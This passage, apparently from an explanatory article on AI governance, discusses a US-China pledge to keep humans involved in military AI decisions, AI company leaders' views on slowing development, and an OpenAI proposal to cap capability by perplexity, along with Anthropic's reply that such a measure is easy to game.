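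Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Compliance would be hard to check, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or only approved a machine's choice. The agreement also calls for human involvement, whereas the enforcer in *Freeing Thucydides* would control weapons so that no human could order a breach.

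### What companies have proposed

Company leaders have been more willing to discuss limits. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor slowing down if every competitor did the same. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better predictions.

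A shared number would make a limit much easier to state than a phrase like "human level". But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. A company could stop improving its model's predictions of text and instead train it to carry out difficult tasks, making it more capable while its perplexity stayed within the limit. Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate.

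Neither the governments' dialogue nor OpenAI's proposal is an agreement that AI enforces. Even with a measure that nobody could game, each company would need evidence about its competitors' unreleased models. Outside evaluators could supply some of that evidence, but they couldn't stop a company that decided to exceed the limit.
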